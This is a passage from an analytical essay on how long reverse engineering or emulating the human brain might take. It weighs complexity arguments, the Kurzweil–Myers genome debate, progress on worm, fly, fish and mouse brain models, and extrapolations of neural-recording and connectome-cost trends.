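Turing's challenge let people see only the program's replies. Neuroscientists can record from individual neurons, stimulate them and trace their connections, so they can test a model of one neuron against the signals that enter and leave it, without a model of the rest of the brain. If a million neurons of one type follow the same equation, researchers need to find the equation only once and then measure how each neuron differs. Measuring them may still be an enormous amount of work, but that work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

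How much this helps depends on whether the brain's parts can be studied separately. Christof Koch, then chief scientist of the Allen Institute, was sceptical in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012) of predictions that computers would be able to simulate a whole human brain within a decade. He argued that living systems have huge numbers of very different components, which interact over distances from nanometres to metres and times from microseconds to years, and that understanding them completely requires probing a large fraction of those interactions.

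Koch also calculated that working through all the possible interactions in a visual cortex of 2 million neurons would take about 10 million years, even if technology kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains how in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. The calculation uses Bell numbers, which count the ways of sorting a set of objects into groups. Three objects can be sorted in 5 ways and ten objects in 115,975.

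This is another exhaustive search, and Koch himself suggested how to avoid it. Engineers group the components of a circuit into modules so they can study each module separately and then how the modules interact. If ten components form two independent modules of five, each module has 52 possible groupings and the pair has 2, which makes 106 cases to check instead of 115,975.

Jogalekar thinks the brain is probably modular, but he points out that nobody knows how to define its modules or how many there are. Adding one more protein to a group might change the group's behaviour in a way nobody could have predicted. The modules might even change from moment to moment.

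Some evidence already suggests that the brain is easier to read than a good cipher. Thwaites and colleagues mention hearing aids and prosthetic limbs that use approximations of the nervous system's equations, and these devices work even though their designers know only a small part of the mathematics. Knowing a small part of a good cipher is little or no help in reading a message. But brains did not evolve to be easy for scientists to understand, and the parts researchers have described so far may be the easiest ones.

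A weaker version of the search-space argument still holds. Nobody will get a full mathematical description of a brain just by watching its owner's behavior, just as nobody could recover the state of a writer's brain from a diary. Researchers need to take a vast number of measurements inside the brain, and how long that takes depends on how fast they can measure.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different argument based on complexity in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines more intelligent than people to bring about a "singularity" by 2045.

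AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or inventing something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would happen by 2045. They argued that neuroscience would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain in time, but that it advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as long-term potentiation, in which synapses become stronger with use. They also argued that each advance reveals more complexity and so slows the next, an effect they called the complexity brake.

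The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves's claim that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Their reason, given in a passage in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, was that evolution has precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. If so, studying one structure may teach researchers little about the next.

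The complexity brake plausibly describes what neuroscientists often experience. A single presynaptic terminal, the part of a neuron that releases chemicals at a synapse, has about 1,000 proteins, which would surprise anyone who thought of synapses as simple switches. But finding more complexity doesn't always slow researchers down. Some of the detail may not matter for their purpose, and better tools may help them handle the rest faster. Allen and Greaves would need evidence that the difficulty of each advance is growing faster than researchers' ability to make it, and examples of surprising discoveries can't show that.

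The complexity brake also affects some goals more than others. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replies that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already argued that a scan can't complete a model without a good understanding of how the parts behave. The enthusiasts who copied an old processor from photographs could run the copy without explaining how it played Donkey Kong, but they had to know what a transistor does.

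Discovering complexity below the level of detail that an emulation needs won't delay the emulation. The complexity brake is therefore a much stronger reason to expect slow progress towards a complete explanation of the brain than towards an emulation.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil (2011) answered within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. One of those arguments is that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit into the genome.

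Kurzweil's calculation starts with the 3 billion base pairs of human DNA. At two bits each, they hold 6 billion bits, which he rounded to about 800 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he estimated that it could be compressed to 50 million bytes. He assigned about half of this to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of computer code. His figures for the useful information vary, from 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* to between 30 and 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

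The variation hardly matters, because the brain's wiring would take up far more space. A list of the 100 trillion synapses, recording which of the 86 billion neurons each one leads to, would need about 36 bits per entry and about 450 trillion bytes in total, some nine million times as much as the compressed genome. Kurzweil infers that the genome must specify processes that begin with random connections and then organise themselves. If he is right, the connections can't each have evolved separately, and researchers who understand one piece of a repeated pattern will understand much of the rest.

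In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist Myers objects that the genome contains instructions for making molecular tools and switching them on and off, not a plan of the brain. The brain's structure comes from billions of cells interacting with each other and their environment as the brain develops. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long, which he says would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists can't read its function from those bytes, so they had to find out by experiment how it interacts with other proteins to control cell growth. AI programs have since become good at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which Myers called an essential first step, but biologists can't work out everything a protein does in a living cell from its shape alone.

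Kurzweil protested that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, and was using the genome only to estimate how complex the brain's design is. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that both men agree researchers have to examine the brain itself, but they still disagree about whether the size of the genome limits the brain's complexity. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must contain very little information, even though a perfect copy of the processor wouldn't include that software.

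Information theory can settle part of this. The shortest description of a finished brain can't be much longer than

genome + the egg cell and the laws of chemistry + chance events + experience,

where each term stands for the length of its own shortest description. Kurzweil is right that fixed rules add almost nothing to the total, however elaborate their results look. A short program can print a trillion digits of pi, so those digits have a short description. But Myers is right that the genome is only one of the terms. A lifetime of experience, like the software on a computer, comes from outside.

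The genome argument has some force for a typical newborn's brain. Nobody needs to reproduce every chance event in one baby's development, because another set of chance events would produce another normal brain. This is a reason to hope that the principles of brain development are compact, as Lillicrap and Kording also expect. The argument doesn't help with emulating a particular adult, whose memories aren't in the genome. Researchers would have to measure whatever stores those memories.

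Even a compact design may take a long time to find. Turing's program took up only 5,000 bytes, and he defied anyone to work it out from its replies. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain's design is 5,000 times larger. Neither the number of possible brains nor the size of the genome shows how long the search will take.

### What happened when neuroscientists studied a chip

The processor that Jonas and Kording studied was tiny compared with a brain, and they had complete access to it. If complexity and missing data were the only obstacles, the methods of neuroscience should have explained the chip. It was a good test because engineers already know how it works, so they can recognise a correct explanation.

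Besides disabling transistors, Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip ran the three games. They treated a transistor's switching like a neuron's spike and analysed the recordings in several standard ways.

- **Tuning.** Neuroscientists often look for the stimulus that makes a neuron most active. Some transistors were most active when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, although no transistor has the job of representing brightness.
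- **Regional rhythms.** Averaging the activity over patches of the chip produced rhythms like those that electrodes pick up in brains. They looked meaningful but didn't reveal what the chip was computing.
- **Influence between regions.** Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal helps to predict another, suggested which parts of the chip affected which. It didn't show what they were passing on.
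- **Shared patterns.** Reducing all the activity to a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording could identify them because they already knew what to look for.

None of this amounted to the engineers' explanation. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said there is an "incredibly vast" gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps to compute. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told the magazine that brain research has the same problem, since scientists can link functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

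Critics reply that a brain isn't much like a chip. A comment on Slashdot quotes Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist in France, who thinks this processor is about as different from a brain as it could be. In NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster argues that a program usually runs or crashes when a transistor fails, while losing some neurons is more likely to change behaviour slightly. Experiments that disable parts of a brain may therefore reveal more about its modules than the same experiments reveal about a chip. Benster still finds it hard to see how disabling transistors could show how the processor works.

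His objection weakens the comparison for experiments on damage, but it is less persuasive for the rest of the study, because the chip was easier to investigate in other ways. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, it has far fewer types of component than a brain, which has thousands of types of neuron and synapse. The recordings were also complete and free of noise. A method that produces convincing but meaningless results under those conditions could do the same in a brain, where nobody knows the right answer to check them against.

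The study is a good reason to doubt that larger datasets alone will explain the brain. But Jonas and Kording applied existing methods to one chip, mostly without testing theories of what it was for. A researcher who suspected that it did binary arithmetic could have designed an experiment to find out. The results are little evidence of how quickly neuroscientists will develop better theories and methods.

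Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison because they learn from experience. Knowing all the weights wasn't enough to explain the networks that Lillicrap and Kording discussed in 2019. Ganguli (2026), in the journal Daedalus, says scientists barely understand what today's large AI systems can do or where they are fragile.

Some AI researchers use the same kind of test as Jonas and Kording. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a test of whether a newer method could recover a mechanism that earlier work had already identified in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model uses this mechanism in a task where it has to produce a larger number than the one it has seen. Repeating tests like this as methods change would show whether researchers are getting better at explaining complicated networks, and how fast. Neither the search-space argument nor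 the complexity brake includes such a measurement.

### From complexity to a number of years

The thousand years and the 10 million years both assume that researchers would have to search through the possibilities more or less exhaustively. Without that assumption, a forecaster has to estimate how much work there is and how the pace of work will change. A simple model shows how much depends on those estimates. Suppose the job has N stages, the first takes a years, and each later stage takes r times as long as the one before. The total time is

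T = a(1 + r + r² + … + rᴺ⁻¹).

A complexity brake that is stronger than any improvement in tools makes r greater than 1. With ten stages and five years for the first, all of them invented for illustration, the totals are:

| Time for each stage compared with the one before | Total for ten stages |
|---|---|
| 20% less | 22 years |
| The same | 50 years |
| 20% more | 130 years |
| 50% more | 567 years |

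Doubling the number of stages to twenty raises the estimate from 130 years to 933. But if there are ten stages, each needing 20% more work than the last, and better tools and more staff let researchers work 30% faster at each stage than at the one before, the job takes 36 years, even though the brake still applies.

Nobody knows the right values for the brain. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no baseline for how much we know now, how much we need to know, or how fast we are learning it, and asked why he hadn't said 5 years, or 50. The same question applies to anyone who says a thousand. AI Impacts similarly criticizes Allen and Greaves, because even if progress is slow and much work remains, it is hard to tell whether researchers will finish by a particular date.

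The brain's complexity is a good reason to distrust a forecast of ten or twenty years with no explanation of how researchers will make the necessary measurements and develop the necessary theories. But forecasters can't tell from complexity whether the work will take 50 years or 500. They need to know how fast researchers are progressing, preferably on a nervous system small enough to finish reverse engineering.

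## What does slow progress on worm and fly brains show?

In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published the first complete connectome, the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, nobody has a validated emulation of the worm's 302 neurons. The human brain has nearly 300 million times as many, which can make emulating it seem centuries away.

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the geneticist George Church make the first part of this argument in Scientific American's *Technologies for Hacking the Brain*. They write that the worm's wiring diagram didn't explain how the connections produce even simple behaviours such as feeding and sex, because researchers lacked data relating the neurons' activity to those behaviours. But they were arguing for better recording tools, and they don't use the worm to predict when the human brain will be reverse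 engineered. A forecast of centuries also requires assuming that researchers have been working seriously on the worm for forty years and that the time needed grows with the number of neurons.

The second assumption gives absurd results if the growth is proportional. If the worm's 302 neurons take forty years, the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000, would take more than 18,000 years, and a human's would take 11 billion. Yet researchers already have a model of the fly's brain that has correctly predicted the results of many experiments, so something other than the number of neurons must have held up work on the worm.

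### Why the wiring map wasn't enough

The 1986 map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that White's team pieced it together from five worms. Later maps of individual worms suggest that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so the 1986 map didn't show the exact wiring of any one worm. Even a perfect map would have lacked most of the information a modeller needs.

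A synapse can excite or inhibit the next neuron, strongly or weakly. Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and how big it is, but they contain little information about its receptors or its effect on the next cell. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found that a model of the fly's visual system depended heavily on correctly specifying whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, as well as on the correct wiring. Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that let electrical charge in and out, so two neurons with the same inputs may respond differently.

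Some signals travel outside the wiring. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, and many spread beyond the synapse. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of these chemicals, and biologists have found 461 pairings between a peptide and a receptor it activates. Some neuropeptides take effect within seconds and others over hours. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring diagram, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

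Recording every neuron wouldn't necessarily supply the missing numbers either. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder used a model with only three cells and seven synapses to simulate a circuit that makes part of a crustacean's stomach contract rhythmically. They made five versions of each of two cells and six of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, which produced 20.25 million combinations. About 450,000, roughly 2%, generated a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. Circuits with almost identical rhythms could have very different synapse strengths and ion channels.

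Even a perfect recording of the rhythm would therefore not be enough to identify which of those 450,000 circuits the animal had. This matters for emulation because circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may behave differently when disturbed. But the study is also mildly encouraging, because if so many combinations work, an emulation may not need the exact strength of every synapse.

Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by stimulating or silencing neurons and comparing the effects in the animal and in the model. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

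### How far the models have got

No animal yet has both a complete wiring map and fast recordings of nearly all its neurons. These are the measurements that Zanichelli and colleagues report:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Complete maps from several animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with people still correcting the tracing in 2025 | 70 to 80%, about once a second |
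| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of the brain and nerve cord | Those in the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1% |

The best-known worm model is OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body and receive no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do. The correlations between its neurons' activity also resemble those recorded in real worms. However, its designers checked only five neurons against electrical measurements, and they tuned the synapses until the network reproduced the recorded pattern. As the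 crustacean simulations showed, such a fit doesn't mean that the synapses are right. The model also omits more than half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of its other behaviour.

Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without using the worms' wiring. The networks could predict that activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Their errors shrank as the amount of data grew, and at that rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Such a program would be a simulation, since it doesn't have to work the way a worm does. But the estimate suggests how little data researchers have, even for an animal that is cheap to breed.

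Work on the larval zebrafish has the opposite strengths, because the recordings are excellent but the wiring diagram is unfinished. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 neurons that help to control the eyes, using the connections they had traced in one fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to the position of the eye, as recorded in 20 other fish. It covers only about 2% of the brain and reduces each neuron to a firing rate.

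Liu and colleagues built a virtual fish and a robot that hold their position in moving water by sight, as real larvae do, but each unit in their network represents a population of neurons. Immer and colleagues trained a model on two hours of recordings from one fish to predict activity across nearly the entire brain. Its long-range predictions are still poor, and it has no body or sensory input.

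Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fruit fly brain in 2024, in the same issue of Nature as the connectome it uses. The model has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. All the neurons follow the same simple rule. Inputs push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron spikes if the voltage crosses a threshold. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Shiu's team determined whether each neuron excites or inhibits others by using software that predicts its neurotransmitter from the microscope images.

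The only number they still had to set was the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed to be the same everywhere. They adjusted it until stimulating the neurons that taste sugar made a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments in which researchers had recorded, silenced or activated neurons in real flies. The predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases, and the model led them to discover that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

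This is impressive, because a model with one adjustable number is hard to tune to give the right answers. But the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, and the model was calibrated on the feeding circuit. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It leaves out gap junctions, learning and hunger, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they only excited other cells. A score of 91% on feeding and grooming is weak evidence about whether the model could reproduce courtship or memory for smells.

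The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Software found 523 million synapses among about 120,000 neurons, but people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons by 2025. The map doesn't predict anything by itself. Modellers have separately built a model of a column of the mouse's visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

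A much larger simulation followed in November 2025, when Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute announced what the institute called a virtual copy of the whole mouse cortex. It has almost 10 million neurons in 86 regions, joined by 26 billion synapses, and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The team used databases of cell types and connections between regions. They can't have copied the wiring synapse by synapse, because nobody has mapped the whole mouse cortex in that much detail.

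Calling the simulation a "copy" is therefore generous. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be unfinished or wrong. This one lacks plasticity (the ability of connections to change), neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. The announcement doesn't report any correct predictions about a living mouse. The simulation does show that computing power is no longer the main obstacle at this scale, and Arkhipov thinks a whole monkey brain could fit on the same machine. A realistic model would need far more experimental data.

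### Did a company upload a fly in 2026?

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

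Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Its engineers joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to a virtual body that other researchers had published. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon used a handful of these as controls, such as two for steering and one for speed, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each affected the body. Separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual model had so little influence on the virtual fly's behavior that Eon calls the model's activity somewhat "decorative".

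The virtual fly thus walks for different reasons from a real one, and by the definitions used here it isn't a whole brain emulation. Neuroscientists quoted in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord. Eon warns against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. Shiu, now its head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

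Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington criticized Eon's work through a parody, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They attached a model based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, and only the translating network had learned anything. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network might also produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon's model was.

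Brunton's criticism may not fit what Eon did. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to join the pieces. But Eon describes links chosen by hand and walking programs trained by imitation, and it released no paper or code with the video. Brunton's team also hadn't tried a random network in place of the worm's. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife noted that worms crawl by rhythmic undulation, so their wiring may have contributed a useful rhythm.

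Realistic walking is weak evidence that the model of the brain is right. The 164 comparisons with real flies are much stronger evidence, because nobody had trained Shiu's original model to produce the behaviour.

### What held the worm back?

Forty years have passed since White's map, but for most of that time nobody could have collected the data for an emulation. Researchers first used light to control neurons in a worm in 2005. Reliable labels for telling neurons apart in a living worm became available in 2021, and Randi's measurements of how signals spread followed in 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues describe only a few attempts at a comprehensive model before OpenWorm, including one in the late 1990s that never got beyond planning.

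The effort was also small and scattered. Laboratories usually had grants for narrow questions, such as what one gene or neuron does, and collected their data in different formats. No laboratory had all the skills needed to build a complete model. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called for a single well-funded institute for *C. elegans*, like the Allen Institute, but Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no such organisation in 2025.

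The worm is harder to study than its size suggests. Its body bends constantly, so software has to follow each neuron as it moves. Electrical recordings require cutting through a tough outer layer and holding the animal still. Many of its neurons signal with small, graded changes in voltage instead of spikes. Fluorescent sensors have trouble detecting these changes, and a model that only tracks spikes can't represent them. The worm also relies heavily on signals outside its synapses. Fly neurons are a better match for simple models in this respect, which helps explain how research on an animal with 460 times as many neurons could catch up so fast.

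These are good reasons not to count all forty years since 1986 as failure. But they don't show that more money would have produced an emulation by now, because nobody has tried spending it. The worm also has large advantages: it is transparent, cheap and nearly the same from one animal to the next, and an ordinary computer can run a model of it. If a well-funded team measured every neuron's responses and still couldn't reproduce the worm's behaviour, that would be much more worrying than the record so far.

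Money may remain scarce, of course, but a shortage of money isn't evidence about the difficulty of brains.

### Are fish and fly emulations three to eight years away?

This estimate comes from the Allen Institute article on the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, which attributes it only to "scientists". Counting from May 2026, it means between 2029 and 2034. MxSchons, the company that coordinated the work, gives a more cautious summary of the findings in its *Press & Media*, calling faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons "increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade", at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither account explains how the dates were calculated, and the estimate holds only if someone funds the work.

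The wiring diagrams should be ready in time. According to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*, in June 2026 Nature published a map of a fly's whole nervous system, which has about 160,000 neurons. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the first complete fish connectome within a year or two. It will come from a fish whose activity researchers have already recorded, so modellers can compare structure and function in the same animal.

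The other measurements are further behind. Air-filled tubes run through the fly's brain and scatter light, which makes it hard to see individual neurons deep inside. Fish larvae are transparent, but the usual recordings are about a hundred times too slow for their fastest neurons. A faster method has recorded about a quarter to a third of the brain in one fish. Larvae also grow up too quickly for anyone to stimulate all 100,000 neurons one by one. Hardly any tools exist for watching neuropeptides at work in either animal.

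Three years therefore looks too short for a model that would behave like a fly in situations its builders hadn't prepared for. Eight years seems possible with enough money, but would surprise the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of emulating even the much smaller worm brain by 2045. That survey used a strict definition of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that their field has no standard tests, so if a company announced a "full emulation" of a fly in 2030, people could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

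About ten years ago, Yuste and Church wrote in Scientific American that an intensive effort might let researchers image and control "a large number" of a fly's neurons within perhaps five years. By 2023, one group could record single cells in the upper third of the fly's brain, and genetic tools let scientists switch chosen types of neuron on or off. Whether that counts as a success depends on what "a large number" means.

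Another reason for caution is that Shiu is both a co-author of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues and an executive at a company that wants to build emulations. He publicly corrected the company's claim, which counts in his favour, but the estimate would be more convincing if people without a stake in the field had also made it.

### From the worm to the human brain

The worm's history gives strong reason not to assume that a wiring map will reveal what a nervous system does. This matters more for humans than for worms, because researchers can make up for the gaps in a worm's map by stimulating and recording every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only a small part of any mammal's brain for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer what most human neurons do, which nobody has yet managed for a whole worm.

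Shiu's results suggest that such inferences can sometimes work, at least for simple reactions in a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to build on this by measuring structure and function in small animals, learning the rules by which structure predicts function, and then applying those rules to mammals. If human emulation has to follow this route, any delay in learning the rules from the fly or the fish will delay it too. The rules might also fail to carry over from flies to mammals, in which case researchers would have to repeat much of the work in mice.

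The worm is much weaker evidence about how many years a human brain will take. It is a good reason to doubt that an emulation will quickly follow the first human connectome, and it makes a date within the next decade or so very hard to defend. But it is only one small animal, and researchers lacked the necessary tools for most of the time they studied it, so we can't use it to tell whether the wait will be 60 years or 300. Much of the delay came from having to invent methods that researchers can now use on other animals from the start. The time needed for a human brain also depends on how fast those methods improve, and the worm is too small to test that.

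## How long would it take if measured trends continued?

Researchers have measured how fast the methods for recording neurons, mapping their connections and running models of them have improved. To extend one of these trends to the human brain, a forecaster needs its doubling time, the level it has reached and the level required. Then

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(level required ÷ level reached).

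People can reasonably disagree about all three inputs to the formula. Depending on which values are used, it would take between 33 and 220 years at measured trends before we could record every neuron in a human brain.

### Recording every neuron

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. The fitted doubling time was 7.4 ± 0.4 years, based on 56 studies, according to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. At that pace, going from 100 neurons to 86 billion would take 29.7 doublings, or 220 years. A circuit designer named Yongjia also calculated 220 years on a blog at Delft University of Technology, using 100 billion neurons.

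Stevenson and Kording predicted only that physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. That came true, and recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. But 15 years is two doublings. The trend had run for about seven doublings when they measured it, and the 220-year figure assumes that it will continue for another thirty. Musacchio reports that they acknowledged that extending the trend to the whole human brain sounds absurd, but reminded readers that similar extrapolations in computing had once sounded absurd too.

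The doubling time also depends on how the curve is fitted. The neuroscience blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) reanalysed an updated set of electrode recordings. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the neuron counts, which gives every study equal weight. The post instead gave more weight to the largest recordings, which are mostly recent, and found a doubling time of 4.5 years. Allowing the growth rate to increase over time reduced this to 3.6 years. Stevenson then ran his own versions and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

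Changing the recording technology makes an even bigger difference. Electrodes detect each spike almost exactly when it happens. Calcium imaging, which relies on fluorescent molecules, can follow far more cells but times their spikes less precisely. Kording complained in an MIT Technology Review article that at the pace of "Stevenson's law" we'll "all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain". Researchers have since used calcium imaging to record about a million neurons in a mouse. By the article's standard this doesn't count, because the glow comes too late to show exactly when a neuron spiked. The Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which keeps the trend up to date, still covers only electrical recordings.

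Starting from today's million neurons and applying the 7.4-year doubling time gives 121 years. This combines a neuron count from imaging with a doubling time from electrodes. For imaging alone, the xcorr blogger estimated a doubling time of slightly less than two years but warned that new data could change that estimate a lot.

The table shows how long it would take to reach 86 billion neurons under different assumptions. The electrode estimates start from 5,000 neurons, an illustrative figure for the several thousand that the best probes can record.

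| Method | Starting level | Doubling time | Years to 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 5,000 | 7.4 years (Stevenson and Kording) | 178 |
| Electrodes | 5,000 | 5.6 years (Stevenson's slowest later fit) | 135 |
| Electrodes | 5,000 | 3.6 years (xcorr) | 87 |
| Imaging | 1 million | 7.4 years, borrowed from electrodes | 121 |
| Imaging | 1 million | 2 years (xcorr) | 33 |

### Neuron counts and bandwidth

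Zanichelli and colleagues instead measure a recording's bandwidth, which is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of times a second the equipment samples each one, counting at most 200 samples a second. Bandwidth rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. That is 6.6 doublings in 17 years, or one about every 2.6 years. At that rate, the 16.4 doublings between a million neurons and 86 billion would take about 42 years instead of 121.

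But bandwidth depends on how often each neuron is sampled as well as how many neurons are recorded. Sampling 1,000 neurons 200 times a second gives the same bandwidth as sampling 100,000 neurons twice a second. Bandwidth can therefore rise a hundredfold while the number of recorded neurons stays the same.

The estimated wait is longer if bandwidth is used throughout. Max Schons, who led the project behind the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, writes in an essay for Asimov Press that researchers can now record a million cells about 20 times a second. Sampling all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would yield 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. Reaching that rate would take 19.7 doublings, or about 50 years at 2.6 years per doubling.

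Progress since 2008 may also have been unusually fast. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, estimates that data acquisition has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate it doubles every 4.3 years, and the 50 years become 85. Schons puts the growth over the past 40 years at a thousandfold, but his example works out at 20,000-fold, because it starts with five cells sampled 200 times a second. The estimates of past growth differ enough, even within one project, to move the date by decades.

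These figures hold only if recording keeps improving smoothly until it covers every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits may eventually cap how many cells can be recorded at once. The human brain is also milky and scatters light. In the article reposted by KNI, the physicist Michael Roukes suggested that thin silicon pillars throughout the brain could carry light sources and detectors. This method would still require genetically modifying people's neurons to make them glow, which regulators might not allow. Using more electrodes instead would displace and damage more tissue.

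Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, extrapolated from measured trends to estimate that researchers might record every neuron in a mouse's brain between 20 and 100 years later. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

However, recording every neuron may not be necessary. Urai and colleagues describe experiments in which a few patterns of shared activity explain much of what a large group of neurons does. In one study of monkeys' visual cortex, the strongest single pattern predicted the animals' choices almost as well as the complete data did. This is encouraging for the search for general principles, but predicting one choice in a laboratory task is much easier than reproducing everything a brain can do. If scientists can learn to infer function from structure, as Zanichelli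 and colleagues propose, the cost of a human wiring map will matter more for emulation than the recording forecasts of 33 or 220 years.

### The cost of a human connectome

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the 1986 worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. The cost has fallen 165-fold in 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. If costs kept halving at the same rate, the price would fall to $100 billion in about 34 years.

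*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall from $100 to about $1 by 2030, which would make a human map cost $86 billion. To fall that far in five years, the cost would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as before. On the long-run trend, it would still be about $52 per neuron in 2030. Schons expects this faster decline because software is taking over proofreading, the work of correcting mistakes in the traced neurons.

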